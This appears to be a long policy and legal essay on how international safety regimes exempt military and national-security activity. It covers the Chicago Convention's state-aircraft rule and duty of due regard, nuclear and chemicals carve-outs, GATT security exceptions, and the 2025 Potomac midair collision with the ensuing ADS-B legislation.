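# Military and national-security exemptions in international safety rules, and what they imply for AI

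## Why shared safety rules leave the military out, and the forms this takes

Many dangerous technologies cross borders, and so can the harm they do. Governments have responded by agreeing on shared safety rules in many fields, including civil aviation, nuclear power and industrial chemicals. Getting countries to apply the same or equivalent safety rules is called harmonisation. It can be done through treaties, shared technical standards or laws that apply across several countries, such as those of the European Union.

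Most of these arrangements exclude military or national-security activity, in whole or in part, through provisions called carve-outs. The wording of carve-outs varies considerably, and it affects which duties governments still have. For example, the main aviation treaty does not apply to fighter jets, but a government that owns one still has a duty toward the airliners around it. Under the main treaty on reactor safety, which does not apply to military reactors, a government has no duty to its treaty partners regarding those reactors.

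### What a shared safety regime does

Harmonised regimes usually combine common standards, mutual recognition (each country accepts the others' certificates instead of repeating the tests) and a way to check that members comply. Civil aviation has all three. Under the 1944 *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (the Chicago Convention), states work towards uniform standards and notify the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, when their own practice differs. They recognise each other's airworthiness certificates and crew licences if the rules behind them meet the agreed minimum. ICAO also audits how well each state supervises its own industry. An airliner certified in Brazil can therefore fly to Japan without Japanese engineers certifying it again.

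The rules for nuclear power are much looser. Parties to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) accept broad principles rather than detailed standards. Each party reports on its own measures, and the others discuss and question the report at review meetings held at least every three years.

A gap in coverage matters to other countries because an accident in an exempt activity can harm them. The preamble to the nuclear convention acknowledges this risk, and under its articles the countries near a civil plant can expect consultation when a government proposes the plant, information on request so that they can assess the danger themselves, and further information for emergency planning. Countries near a military reactor have no such claim under the convention, though radiation from it could also reach them.

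Aircraft exempt from international civil aviation rules share airspace with aircraft the rules cover, and the same type of aircraft can fall into either group. ICAO's *Secretariat Study on "Civil/State Aircraft"* records a complaint from the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations that states were applying the military exclusion unevenly. The federation was worried about crews who fly airliner-type aircraft across borders for military, police or customs work.

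Mutual recognition depends on each regulator knowing roughly what evidence supports the others' certificates. Foreign regulators have less of this knowledge when a dual-use product, one with both civil and military uses, comes from a military programme they cannot examine.

### Four forms of carve-out

Viñuales (2016), in *Seven Ways of Escaping a Rule*, describes seven ways to leave something outside a rule of international law and calls only one of them a "carve-out". Bartels and Paddeu (2020), in their introduction to the book in which Viñuales's chapter appears, follow another contributor in reducing the variety to two types. A limit on scope means that the rule never covered the conduct. An exception means that the rule covered it but gives way for some independent reason. In their example, killing a mosquito and killing a person in self-defence are both lawful, but only the second needs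 a justification. Much of the practical difference lies in the burden of proof. A state that relies on an exception will often have to show that it qualifies, whereas a state outside the scope of a rule can wait for somebody else to show that the rule applies.

Two forms of military exemption limit what safety rules cover. An exclusion by user depends on who is using the equipment. Some rules exclude aircraft in military, customs or police service, for example, so the same airframe can move in and out of the rules when its user changes. An exclusion by purpose depends on what the equipment or facility is for, as in a treaty that covers only civil nuclear plants.

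Under the other two forms, the rules cover military activity until somebody acts. A security exception allows a state to invoke its security interests to depart from duties that would otherwise bind it. The exception is self-judging if that state alone decides whether it has met the conditions. Under an exemption by permission, an authority releases someone from specific duties for the sake of defence. For example, under Britain's *Defence exemption certificates* (2012), part of the country's rules on enforcing EU chemicals law, the minister may exempt a person or a category of people from one or more provisions. The minister may attach any conditions or time limit, and must put the decision in a written certificate.

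The table compares how these forms work in four regimes: what triggers the exemption, who decides that it applies, whether anyone can review that decision, and what the exempt party must still do for the safety of others (its residual duty). The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) governs trade, not safety, but is included because it contains the best-known security exception in international law. REACH is the EU's main chemicals law.

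| Regime and form | Trigger | Who decides | Review | Residual duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Convention, Article 3 (exclusion by user) | Use in military, customs or police services | In practice, the state that operates the aircraft | Possible, through the treaty's general disputes procedure | Due regard for the safety of civil aircraft |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety (exclusion by purpose) | Anything other than a land-based civil nuclear power plant | In practice, the state with jurisdiction over the site | Consultation among the parties only | None |
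| GATT, Article XXI (security exception) | Action a state considers necessary for its essential security, in listed circumstances | The state that invokes it | Disputed | None in the article |
| REACH, Article 2(3) (exemption by permission) | Necessity in the interests of defence | An authority in each member state | General EU and national law; no special procedure | Every duty the exemption leaves in place, plus any conditions |

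The dispute over GATT's security exception is about whether it is self-judging, meaning that each state decides for itself when it applies. The United States told a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel that national security issues are "political matters not susceptible for review", as quoted in Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*. The panel went ahead anyway in 2019 and, according to *Separating the Political from the Economic*, set out a legal framework for deciding whether a state had properly invoked the exception.

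An exemption by permission can be almost as broad as a total exclusion if the authority granting it is generous, even though it looks like the narrowest form, so it matters who the authority is. Belgium gives decisions on REACH exemptions to its health and defence ministries, according to the European Defence Agency's country guide *Belgium*. The agency's guide *Ireland* names the civil health and safety regulator as the authority there, but notes that Ireland has no procedure for granting such exemptions.

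### The reasons states give

Governments seldom rest a carve-out on a single reason, and their reasons do not all support the same form.

Sovereignty is the broadest reason. Armed forces act for the state itself, and a government that submits them to jointly written rules gives up some control over them. This argument supports exclusion by user, because it depends on whose forces they are, not on what they are doing. Sovereignty also restricts armed forces abroad. The article of the Chicago Convention that exempts military aircraft from the civil rules also forbids them to enter another country's airspace without authorisation, because that country is sovereign too. In trade, the United States uses the same idea to argue for a self-judging security exception, meaning one that each state decides for itself when to invoke.

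Secrecy justifies less than its advocates tend to claim. If a safety report would reveal what a facility does, a state can be given the right to withhold the report while still meeting the standard. Parties to the nuclear convention may protect national-security information even about the civil plants it covers. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the agreed text of a law that widens defence exemptions from several chemicals rules, takes a similar approach to persistent organic pollutants. Member states may make exemptions from the EU's reporting requirements on these pollutants, on defence and security grounds, to protect sensitive information. But they may not add to the exemptions from the bans themselves that the international treaty on these pollutants allows, unless they have refused to accept the listing of a particular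 chemical.

A more specific claim is that a safety rule would make forces less effective in combat. For example, a civil rule might ban a substance that a weapon needs and that has no good substitute. Such claims suit exemption by permission because officials can examine them one at a time. They don't justify exempting the boilers in a barracks. In a war, when nobody has time to apply for permission, the same concern tends to favour a security exception.

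The burden of compliance is a weaker reason to exempt the military. The EU text opens with the need to remove "regulatory and administrative burdens" so that governments can invest in defence faster. But civilian firms bear those burdens too, and lawmakers thought the protection justified them when they imposed the rules. At most, the burden supports permitting exemptions under certain conditions. The drafters may have recognised this, since a later recital limits the exemptions to cases where they are justified as necessary in the interests of defence.

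The remaining reason is that governments do not want rivals to inspect their militaries, which matters most where harmonisation includes review by other governments. Any party to the nuclear convention may seek clarification of any other party's report, and few governments would welcome such questions about a reactor that drives a submarine. Exclusion by purpose avoids them by keeping the whole facility out of the process. But it goes further than this reason requires, because a government can refuse foreign reviewers and still apply the civil standard at home. Armed forces do roughly this when they adopt a parallel military standard, which is their own safety code and often a copy of the civil one.

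### Two views of carve-outs

Political scientists who study treaty design mostly regard flexibility as useful. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) define an escape clause as any provision that lets a country suspend its concessions without violating or abrogating the agreement. They count GATT's national security exception among the treaty's safeguards. In their model, the governments of two countries that trade a single good first bargain over a penalty for using the escape clause. They then set trade barriers over repeated rounds of a version of the prisoners' dilemma, in which each side is tempted to cheat but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. In each round, an unforeseen political shock raises or lowers domestic pressure for protection.

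A simplified model has three quantities: the gain *g* from breaking the rule in a given round, the penalty *k* for using the escape clause, and the loss *L* if the whole agreement collapses. Without an escape clause, a government breaks the agreement whenever *g* is greater than *L*, and cooperation ends. If there is a clause and *k* is lower than *L*, a government under heavy pressure does better to use the clause than to break the agreement. It uses the clause when *g* is greater than *k*, accepts the penalty, and complies again in the next round. If *k* is higher than *L*, nobody uses the clause and severe shocks still destroy the agreement. If *k* is close to zero, governments use the clause even when the gain is tiny. Rosendorff and Milner conclude that states will settle on a moderate penalty, and that an escape clause with no penalty would defeat the agreement because countries would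 "invoke it all the time".

They add that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach. When terms will bind for a long time, each side has reason to hold out for better ones, and a chance to deviate later lowers the stakes. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, compares flexibility provisions to insurance policies and says these provisions bring in more states and allow them to accept deeper commitments. Nearly all treaties have provisions of this general kind. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, examined a random sample of treaties and found that 19 percent had escape clauses and 70 percent had withdrawal clauses. Only about 6 percent had no escape clause, withdrawal clause or time limit.

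Among military carve-outs, the theory fits security exceptions fairly well, but not exclusions by user or purpose. No shock triggers an exclusion, states give up nothing to use it, and the exempt activity never returns to compliance. Helfer connects exclusions to the theory by quoting Richard Bilder's older observation that strong limits on a treaty's subject matter reduce the need for other kinds of protection. On that reading, an exclusion is insurance that every state receives on joining, and the argument for it is that states with large armed forces would otherwise have stayed out. That argument is plausible, but a model of tariffs does not test it.

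Another chapter of Koremenos's book, *(Re)discovering the continent*, suggests a limit to the argument. States may quarrel over which technical standard to adopt, but once they have agreed on one, they have no incentive to defect. The same is true of some safety rules. An air force gains nothing by using its own radio procedures in crowded airspace, so it does not need a way out of a rule it would follow anyway. The argument for flexibility holds only where a safety rule would make the armed forces give up something they value.

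Critics of carve-outs argue that they remove the riskiest activity from the regime, since armed forces may run equipment closer to its limits, and under more secrecy, than civil operators do. Helfer reports a similar worry about escape clauses, that they permit deviation precisely when compliance matters most. Partners who expect others to exploit this flexibility also have less reason to invest in their own compliance.

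The record on penalties gives the critics some support. States invoked GATT's ordinary safeguards clause, which covers sudden surges of imports, 150 times between 1950 and 1994. Helfer notes that compensation and retaliation, which were meant to deter misuse of the clause, dwindled to a trivial role. Scrutiny took their place: a state had to meet stated criteria, and others could challenge its claim before the WTO. Governments resist this kind of scrutiny when they plead national security. A security exception with neither compensation nor review has a *k* close to zero, so in theory states should use it constantly, but for a long time they did not. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, describes more than seven decades of self-restraint over GATT's security exception, followed in recent years by a proliferation of trade restrictions in its name. Fear of what others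 would do with the same excuse can evidently restrain states without a formal penalty, though not indefinitely.

Many human-rights treaties allow governments to suspend certain rights in an emergency. Helfer summarises two studies, which found that stable democracies with strong courts were the most likely to use these clauses, and generally stated which rights they were suspending and for how long. Where courts were weak, governments that used the clauses tended to keep rights suspended for years without explanation, and autocracies committed more violations during declared emergencies. If armed forces behave similarly, the danger of a military exemption depends heavily on domestic oversight, and is greatest in the countries that foreign governments can learn least about.

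Which view is right about a particular treaty depends on what the states would have signed without the carve-out. If they would have accepted rules for their armed forces too, the carve-out reduced safety. If the main military powers would have stayed out, it brought their civil activity under the rules without losing any military coverage they would have accepted. Negotiators rarely have to choose between a full carve-out and none, though. Koremenos argues that the details of escape clauses, such as whether a state needs approval to use one, are meant to prevent opportunism while keeping flexibility. A military carve-out can do the same if it leaves states with a residual duty or gives someone else a right to review their decision to use it.

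## State aircraft and the duty of due regard

Article 3 of the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* sets the terms on which military and civil aircraft share airspace. Its four short paragraphs have not changed since 1944.

### The four paragraphs of Article 3

Paragraph (a) limits the treaty to civil aircraft. State aircraft therefore don't need the internationally recognised certificates and licences that civil aircraft carry, and armed forces mostly certify their aircraft under their own codes. The treaty's rules on accident inquiries don't cover state aircraft either. Governments may still apply those rules to military crashes, as ICAO's Secretariat notes in its study of the article, and some countries have a separate procedure for military aircraft.

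Under paragraph (b), state aircraft are those "used in military, customs and police services". The Secretariat reads this as a test of how an aircraft is used, so ownership, registration, markings and the kind of operator matter only as evidence of that use.

Governments had already tried classifying aircraft by their technical characteristics instead. The Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from having an air force after the First World War, so the victors needed a way to tell military aircraft from commercial ones. Their expert commission said this was impossible, but they insisted, and in 1922 it produced the "Nine Rules", which sorted aircraft by engine size, speed, useful load and similar measures. Governments soon found that many civil aircraft fitted the military description, and they dropped the rules.

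At Chicago in 1944, the first American draft excluded "military, naval, customs and police aircraft", which still classified the aircraft itself rather than its use. The drafting committee changed this to aircraft *used in* such services and left no official record of its reasons. Its chairman said in 1949 that the committee knew the wording was vague but thought it more practical than any earlier attempt at a definition.

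Under paragraph (c), a state aircraft may not fly over or land in another country without that country's authorisation. Article 5 allows civil aircraft on non-scheduled flights to cross a member state's territory, and make technical stops there, without asking first. State aircraft are exempt from the civil rules, but they also do not have this freedom.

Sweden proposed what became paragraph (d), in which states undertake to have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft "when issuing regulations for their state aircraft". The duty falls on the officials who write military flying rules, not on the pilot. The paragraph sets no standard for how much regard is due, requires no reporting and does not protect other state aircraft. Each government may choose how to meet the duty, which makes the paragraph tolerable to armed forces and a possible model for AI rules.

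### Use against registration

A police helicopter on the civil register is fairly clearly a state aircraft when the police are using it for police work. Some argue that the word "deemed" in paragraph (b) only creates a presumption, so a government could bring evidence that a particular police flight was civil. ICAO's Secretariat disagrees because the text uses "shall be deemed", and drafters who wanted to allow exceptions would have written "may".

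A head of state's aircraft is harder to classify, because the list of services does not mention it. The Secretariat reports that most opinion is against treating it as a state aircraft. One argument for doing so is that the drafters knew governments flew aircraft for other official purposes, and that states would never have agreed to put those flights under such detailed rules. But the 1919 Paris Convention, which the Chicago treaty replaced, already treated every government aircraft outside the military, customs and police services as private. States also had less to fear from the Chicago system, since they can notify a difference from an ICAO standard, while the commission set up in 1919 could bind them. Several later air treaties also exclude only those three services. On the majority view, a president who travels with a civilian crew on a government-owned jet is on a civil flight. Many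 heads of state fly with their air force, however, and that probably makes the aircraft a state aircraft because it is in military service.

No general rule determines whether a chartered airliner carrying troops is a state aircraft. The Secretariat lists eleven factors to weigh, which conflict on a typical charter. The passengers are soldiers, the public cannot buy a seat, and the destination may be near a war, all of which suggest military service. But a private company owns the aircraft, and its civilian pilots have filed an ordinary flight plan and carry the usual civil documents. Weapons in the hold do not by themselves make the aircraft military, because another article of the treaty covers munitions carried on civil aircraft. The Secretariat says that the list is incomplete and that the weight of each factor varies with the facts, so two governments could apply the list honestly and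 reach different conclusions.

In two cases in the 1980s, governments disagreed about whether an aircraft was a state aircraft. In October 1985, American military aircraft intercepted an EgyptAir flight from Cairo to Tunis and made it land in Sicily, because people linked to the hijacking of the cruise ship *Achille Lauro* were on board. The captain considered the flight a civil charter. The US government called the plane a state aircraft, citing its exclusively governmental purpose, the armed military personnel on board and the secrecy of the mission. Four months later, Israeli fighters forced down a Libyan Arab Airlines aircraft that was taking Syrian officials from Tripoli to Damascus. Israel told the ICAO Council that the Council had no competence over the matter because the plane was a state aircraft. Libya produced the plane's civil registration and airworthiness certificates. Several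 Council members had doubts, but the Council condemned the interception as an act against international civil aviation.

In both cases, the government that had forced the aircraft down called it a state aircraft, because state aircraft have fewer protections. The user's opponents were trying to impose an exclusion by user, which people usually think of as a privilege that the user claims.

The most important of those protections is Article 3 *bis*, which ICAO's members adopted in 1984, the year after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing 269 people. States must not use weapons against civil aircraft in flight or endanger the people on board when intercepting one. They may still order an aircraft crossing their territory without permission to land, and they keep their right of self-defence under the UN Charter. The article covers only civil aircraft,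 so its protection also depends on the vague test in Article 3(b).

Airline pilots bear much of the risk of a wrong guess about an aircraft's status, and their international federation campaigned for years for a clearer rule. It proposed that flight plans state when an aircraft is on state service. The Secretariat objected that one government's label would not bind the country being overflown. It did not want to amend Article 3 either, because it thought any wording would leave grey areas and changing so basic a provision might have unforeseen effects elsewhere in the treaty. An amendment would also have needed 121 ratifications, and after nine years Article 3 *bis* had only 70 of the 102 it required (it came into force in 1998). The Secretariat recommended that the Council adopt an agreed interpretation instead.

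### Due regard over the high seas

Over the high seas, civil aircraft must follow the rules of the air that ICAO has adopted under the Chicago Convention. Military aircraft are exempt, so the safety of an airliner flying near them depends heavily on how the militaries operating them interpret the duty of due regard.

Department of Defense Instruction 4540.01, *Use of International Airspace by U.S. Military Aircraft and for Missile and Projectile Firings* (2015), sets out how the United States interprets due regard. On routine point-to-point flights, American military crews should follow ICAO procedures when this is practical and compatible with the mission. For classified missions, aircraft carrier operations and some other flights, they may operate under due regard instead. The military commander then takes over from air traffic control the responsibility for keeping clear of other aircraft,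 whose pilots may never learn that the military flight was there. The crew must have some way to detect those aircraft, such as flying in weather clear enough to see them, staying within the coverage and radio range of a radar station, or carrying a suitable radar.

This is a reasonable and fairly demanding reading of paragraph (d). But it is a national policy, so the United States can change it alone and other countries need not copy it. The best-known disputes over due regard have been about encounters between two state aircraft, which paragraph (d) does not mention.

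On 1 April 2001, a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter about 70 miles from the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged EP-3 landed at a Chinese military airfield without permission, and China held its 24 crew members for eleven days. American officials said the EP-3 had been flying straight and level in international airspace, where every country may fly, and that the fighter had approached dangerously close. They interpreted due regard as a rule about safe flying, which they believed the fighter pilot had broken.

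China's foreign ministry said that the American aircraft had suddenly turned into the fighter. The collision took place above China's exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea up to 200 nautical miles from the coast in which a state controls fishing and other resources. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, other states using this zone must have due regard to the coastal state's rights. China argued that, whichever aircraft had turned, spying on China from the zone exceeded the freedom of overflight. Most maritime states reject this because the zone gives the coastal state economic rights, not control over military flights. But "due regard" was vague enough for China to interpret a duty about collisions as one about intelligence gathering.

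The unauthorised landing also raised a question under paragraph (c). The United States maintained that an aircraft in distress may land without clearance, though it told China in a letter that it was "very sorry" the crew had landed without it. The two governments did not settle the legal question. In 2014 and 2015 they agreed on non-binding rules of behaviour for encounters between their military ships and aircraft, which partly filled the gap left by the treaties.

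On 14 March 2023, two Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9, a large military drone, over the Black Sea. The US military said the fighters dumped fuel on the drone and flew in front of it until one struck its propeller, forcing its operators to bring it down in the sea. It called the interception unsafe and unprofessional, and released video from the drone's camera. Russia's defence ministry denied any contact and said the drone had lost control after manoeuvring sharply. It also said that the drone's transponder, which identifies an aircraft to radar and other traffic, was off, and that the drone had entered an area Russia had declared restricted for its war in Ukraine.

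Russia's second complaint has little support in the Chicago Convention, because Article 9 lets a state close airspace over its own territory but not over international waters. The first complaint is harder for the United States to answer. A drone that does not signal its presence could endanger airliners, and Article 8 requires each state to control pilotless flights so that they do not endanger civil aircraft. Formally, Article 8 covers only civil drones, since Article 3(a) excludes the rest. For a military drone, the question is whether its operators showed due regard, including whether they had another way to see and avoid civil traffic. Neither government referred the matter to anyone who could have settled it.

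### The collision near Reagan National Airport

The worst recent collision between an exempt aircraft and a regulated one happened in domestic airspace, under a single government. At about 8:48 pm on 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 64 people on the jet and the three soldiers in the helicopter.

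The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the collision, and its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, gave Congress the board's full analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. The helicopter was on a training flight for the pilot's annual evaluation with night vision goggles. It was following a published route down the Potomac River with a recommended maximum altitude of 200 feet. The jet was approaching from the south, and the controller had asked its crew to switch to another runway, whose approach path crossed the helicopter route. A helicopter at 200 feet over the eastern shoreline would have passed about 75 feet below an aircraft on that approach.

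When the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, they replied that they had it in sight and asked for visual separation, which meant that they would keep clear of it by eye. They had probably not identified the right aircraft. The jet was one of five aircraft in a line of lights to the south, and because of poor radio reception the crew had missed the word "circling", from which they would have known that the jet was about to turn across their path. Seventeen seconds before the two aircraft collided at 278 feet, the controller told the crew to pass behind the jet, but one of them pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds and blocked the instruction.

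Attention soon turned to ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast). ADS-B Out continually broadcasts an aircraft's position, which it gets from satellite navigation. ADS-B In receives these broadcasts, shows pilots the aircraft around them, and can warn them aloud. Since 2020 almost every aircraft in the busiest American airspace has had to carry and use ADS-B Out, but no general rule requires ADS-B In.

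Military aircraft are exempt from broadcasting when they are on a "sensitive government mission". This exemption is written more narrowly than Article 3, because it depends on the mission rather than on who is flying. But the Department of Defense decided which missions were sensitive, and it classified the helicopter's flight as sensitive because of the routes and landing sites involved, even though the flight was an annual flying test. Roll Call's *NDAA makes exceptions on DC military flight restrictions* (2025) reports that an Army general told senators after the accident that Army policy was to switch off the broadcast for sensitive operations if it would compromise the mission's security or put the crew at risk. Neither condition seems to have applied to that flight.

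The immediate reason the helicopter was not broadcasting was its transponder settings, not the exemption. About eight minutes before the collision, the crew switched the transponder to the mode that should have started the broadcast. The board thinks they probably did this so that controllers and other aircraft could see them near the airport, although Army procedure was not to change modes in flight. The broadcast did not start because the function was disabled in the transponder's settings and its time source was wrong. The settings had probably been wrong since the Army installed the unit in April 2023. A check after installation should have caught the fault but did not, and the Army had no routine for later checks. Inspectors later found wrong time settings on several other helicopters in the same battalion.

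The exemption may still have helped to hide the fault, because an exempt helicopter that broadcast nothing gave no obvious sign that anything was wrong. An airliner that broadcast nothing around Washington for 21 months would have been breaking the rules on every flight, and somebody would probably have asked why.

### How much the missing broadcast mattered

The board concluded that the missing broadcast "did not contribute to this accident". Homendy gave the reasons in the analysis. Radar was already tracking the helicopter through its transponder, and a broadcast would not have appreciably changed the timing of the controller's conflict alert. The jet had no ADS-B In, so its crew would have seen and heard nothing more with a broadcast. Its collision-avoidance system, TCAS II, sends queries to other aircraft's transponders and could not use ADS-B data to determine when to issue a warning.

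That system worked as designed. It gave the crew a spoken "traffic" warning, which pilots may not act on until they have seen the other aircraft. It can also order a climb or descent, but not below 900 feet on a landing approach, where such orders would often be false alarms. The jet was already below that height, so the crew received no such order.

The board then simulated what other equipment would have done. The table sets those results beside what happened.

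| Seconds before the collision | Event | Real or simulated |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | First alert to the jet's crew from an ADS-B In system, giving the helicopter's direction and distance | Simulated |
| 48 | Alert about the jet on the helicopter pilots' tablets | Simulated |
| 35 | Second ADS-B In alert to the jet's crew | Simulated |
| About 20 | Controller asks the helicopter crew whether they have the jet in sight | Real |
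| 19 | Traffic warning from the jet's TCAS II | Real |
| About 1 | Jet's crew sees the helicopter and pulls up | Real |

The second row matters most for the military exemption. The jet was broadcasting, and the helicopter crew's tablets could receive ADS-B traffic information. But the tablets were probably strapped to the pilots' thighs, where someone flying low at night with goggles would rarely look, and their sound did not reach the pilots' helmets. A receiver built into the cockpit would have warned the crew whether or not their own helicopter was transmitting. Receiving reveals nothing to an enemy, so secrecy could not justify going without one. The armed forces had no requirement to fit these receivers, and there was still no requirement when the final report was issued.

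The board's finding that the helicopter's lack of an ADS-B broadcast made no difference applies only to that night and that equipment, and does not show that flying without the broadcast is safe. The missing broadcast would have mattered more if the jet had carried ADS-B In. The board separately criticised the Army procedure that stopped crews from turning on the broadcast in flight. Warning systems that use ADS-B work best when every aircraft transmits, so each exempt flight makes the receivers that other operators buy less useful.

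Most of the blame lay elsewhere. The board's statement of probable cause, as quoted by the California television station KEYT, begins with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civil regulator. The FAA had put a helicopter route close to a runway approach, failed to review it regularly and failed to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. The board also blamed overreliance on pilots' eyesight to keep aircraft apart. The summary in AirlineRatings' *NTSB Final Report* adds the controller's heavy workload, the tower team's loss of awareness and the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear. In the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), 33 of the 50 recommendations are for the FAA, compared with eight for the Army and five for the defence department's aviation policy board.

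The FAA, a civil regulator with full authority over the airspace, therefore did more to cause this accident than the exemption did. Between 2018 and early 2025, helicopters on the two routes past the airport came within 500 feet of an airliner more than five times a month on average. The FAA had the data but did not search it for such encounters. The Army collected no comparable flight data from its own helicopters and did not ask for the FAA's.

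The board wrote that the Army "must take extraordinary care" not to bring unacceptable risk routinely into airspace full of airliners, which is close to the due regard that paragraph (d) requires of governments. The Army could not take that care because it did not measure the danger. American rules let it fly there without receivers, and without broadcasting on missions classed as sensitive. The board also found that the Army's safety monitoring fell short even of the defence department's own requirements. It is difficult to argue that this amounted to due regard, but no foreign state had a reason to complain, and the treaty gives nobody else standing to do so.

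### Congress and the exception

Congress first responded in the defence authorisation act for 2026, the annual law that sets military policy. FLYING, an aviation magazine, says section 373 of the act requires military aircraft to broadcast within 30 miles of Washington, subject to waivers on grounds that include national security. The NTSB strongly opposed the section, arguing that it would give military training missions "unfettered access" and undo improvements made since the accident. AEA's *When ROTOR Meets ALERT*, a trade association article, describes the section as an exemption for certain military helicopters. Both descriptions are fair, because how strict the requirement is depends on how readily officials grant waivers.

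Senators who disliked the section wrote its repeal into a separate bill, the ROTOR Act, which would also have narrowed the meaning of "sensitive government mission" from the day it became law and required ADS-B In on most aircraft. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in December 2025, and according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), it had the support of the White House, the Department of Defense and the NTSB. House leaders brought it up in February 2026 under a fast-track procedure that needs a two-thirds majority, and it failed (McNabb, 2026, *House Blocks ROTOR Act; Focus Shifts to ALERT Act and ADS-B Policy*). In April the House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, a broader bill meant to address all 50 of the NTSB's recommendations.

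Negotiators then spent months merging the two. *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (Funk, 2026) reports that by 17 November they had agreed on what civil aircraft must carry, but not on the military terms. Senator Maria Cantwell, one of the ROTOR Act's sponsors, said that day that military aircraft in shared airspace "must meet the same standards as everyone else". Negotiators needed another three weeks, and the agreement of both chambers' armed services committees, to settle how closely military aircraft would have to meet those standards.

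The leaders announced a compromise on 7 December 2026. Every aircraft that must broadcast, including military aircraft, would also need ADS-B In by the end of 2031. Routine flights, proficiency flights and flights carrying other federal officials would no longer count as sensitive missions, but special mission aircraft would keep an exception (Walsh, 2026, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*). The evaluation flight of January 2025 would almost certainly have lost its exemption.

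The bill would also let outsiders check how agencies use the remaining exception. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), the FAA would review the exceptions every year, and each agency that uses one would face an annual compliance review. The transport department's inspector general would audit the FAA's oversight. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress, would compare how often agencies used the exemption before and after the change. Article 3 has no comparable checks. The military would still decide in the first instance that a mission was sensitive, but outsiders would track how often it did so.

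These checks may do more good than the new definition. The narrower exception would have required the Army helicopter to broadcast on the night of the accident, but its faulty settings would still have prevented it from doing so. Only an inspection would have found the fault. The board has recommended annual inspections of every military aircraft that can broadcast and flies in American airspace.

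The receivers are the part of the bill most likely to prevent a similar collision. ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reports Homendy's view that ADS-B In on both aircraft would have prevented this one. The board was more cautious in its formal findings, concluding that better information could have enabled the jet's crew to act earlier. Even with a minute's notice, two busy pilots might still not have spotted the helicopter against the city lights.

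The compromise had not yet become law on 8 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Congressional Package Would Require ADS-B In by Dec. 31, 2031* (2026). Its sponsors expected to attach it to a larger year-end package. If it passes, the FAA will have a year to make its regulations and its agreements with the military consistent with it.

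## Security exceptions in trade law and who may judge them

No tribunal ruled on the encounters near Hainan and over the Black Sea, because the governments involved never brought their disputes to one. Trade law, by contrast, has both a security exception and a standing system for hearing disputes. Between 2019 and 2022, WTO panels issued seven reports on governments that had invoked the exception. These reports are the best available record of what happens when outsiders judge a claim of national security.

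### Common product rules

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) is the WTO's main treaty on product regulations, including those on safety. It took effect in 1995, replacing a 1979 code that 32 governments had signed, according to *Technical Barriers to Trade*, a training module from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. The agreement contains no safety standards of its own. Article 2.4 requires a member that regulates a product to base the regulation on the relevant international standard, if one exists or is nearly complete, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the regulation's purpose.

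Article 2.2 of the agreement, reproduced in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, bars regulations that restrict trade more than is necessary for a legitimate objective. "National security requirements" come first in its list of example objectives, ahead of health, safety and the environment. A government could therefore set special rules for telephone equipment because it fears spying. But a panel could still ask whether a rule that restricted trade less would have worked, as it could with any other regulation under the article.

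Armed forces seldom need to cite national security under this agreement, because Article 1.4 excludes the specifications that government bodies write for their own purchases. An army ordering trucks, for example, can ignore the international standard for trucks.

### Article XXI and its counterparts

GATT, which covers trade in goods, has a much stronger security clause. Under Article XXI(a), a member need not disclose information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Article XXI(c) allows a member to act on its UN Charter obligations to maintain peace, such as by enforcing Security Council sanctions.

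The disputes are about Article XXI(b), which allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", followed by three circumstances:

- (i) action relating to fissionable materials, such as uranium, or their raw materials;
- (ii) action relating to the arms trade, or to trade in other goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment;
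- (iii) action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

Subparagraph (ii) can cover a wide range of goods, since armies need food and clothing as well as weapons. In 1975 Sweden limited shoe imports, arguing that it needed a domestic shoe industry for its defence planning, but other members were sceptical.

The WTO's agreements on services (GATS) and intellectual property (TRIPS) contain close copies of GATT's Article XXI. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) prints them beside the original. The TRIPS clause, Article 73, is almost word for word the same. Article XIV *bis* of GATS refers to services that provision a military establishment instead of the arms trade. It also requires members to inform the WTO's services council "to the fullest extent possible" of their security measures and when they end. Article XXI has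 no such requirement, although GATT's members agreed in 1982 that they should keep one another informed in the same way.

Newer trade agreements have loosened the clause. The 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada drops the list of circumstances, so each party may apply whatever measures "it considers necessary" for its essential security. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, an Asia-Pacific agreement, keeps the list but adds the protection of critical public infrastructure, whether publicly or privately owned. This includes communications, power and water systems, which many ordinary safety rules also cover.

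### Does Article XXI reach technical regulations?

Article XXI begins "Nothing in this Agreement", which refers to GATT. The TBT agreement is a separate treaty with no equivalent clause. Its preamble recognises that countries may protect their essential security, and one of its provisions lets them withhold sensitive information, but neither is a general exception.

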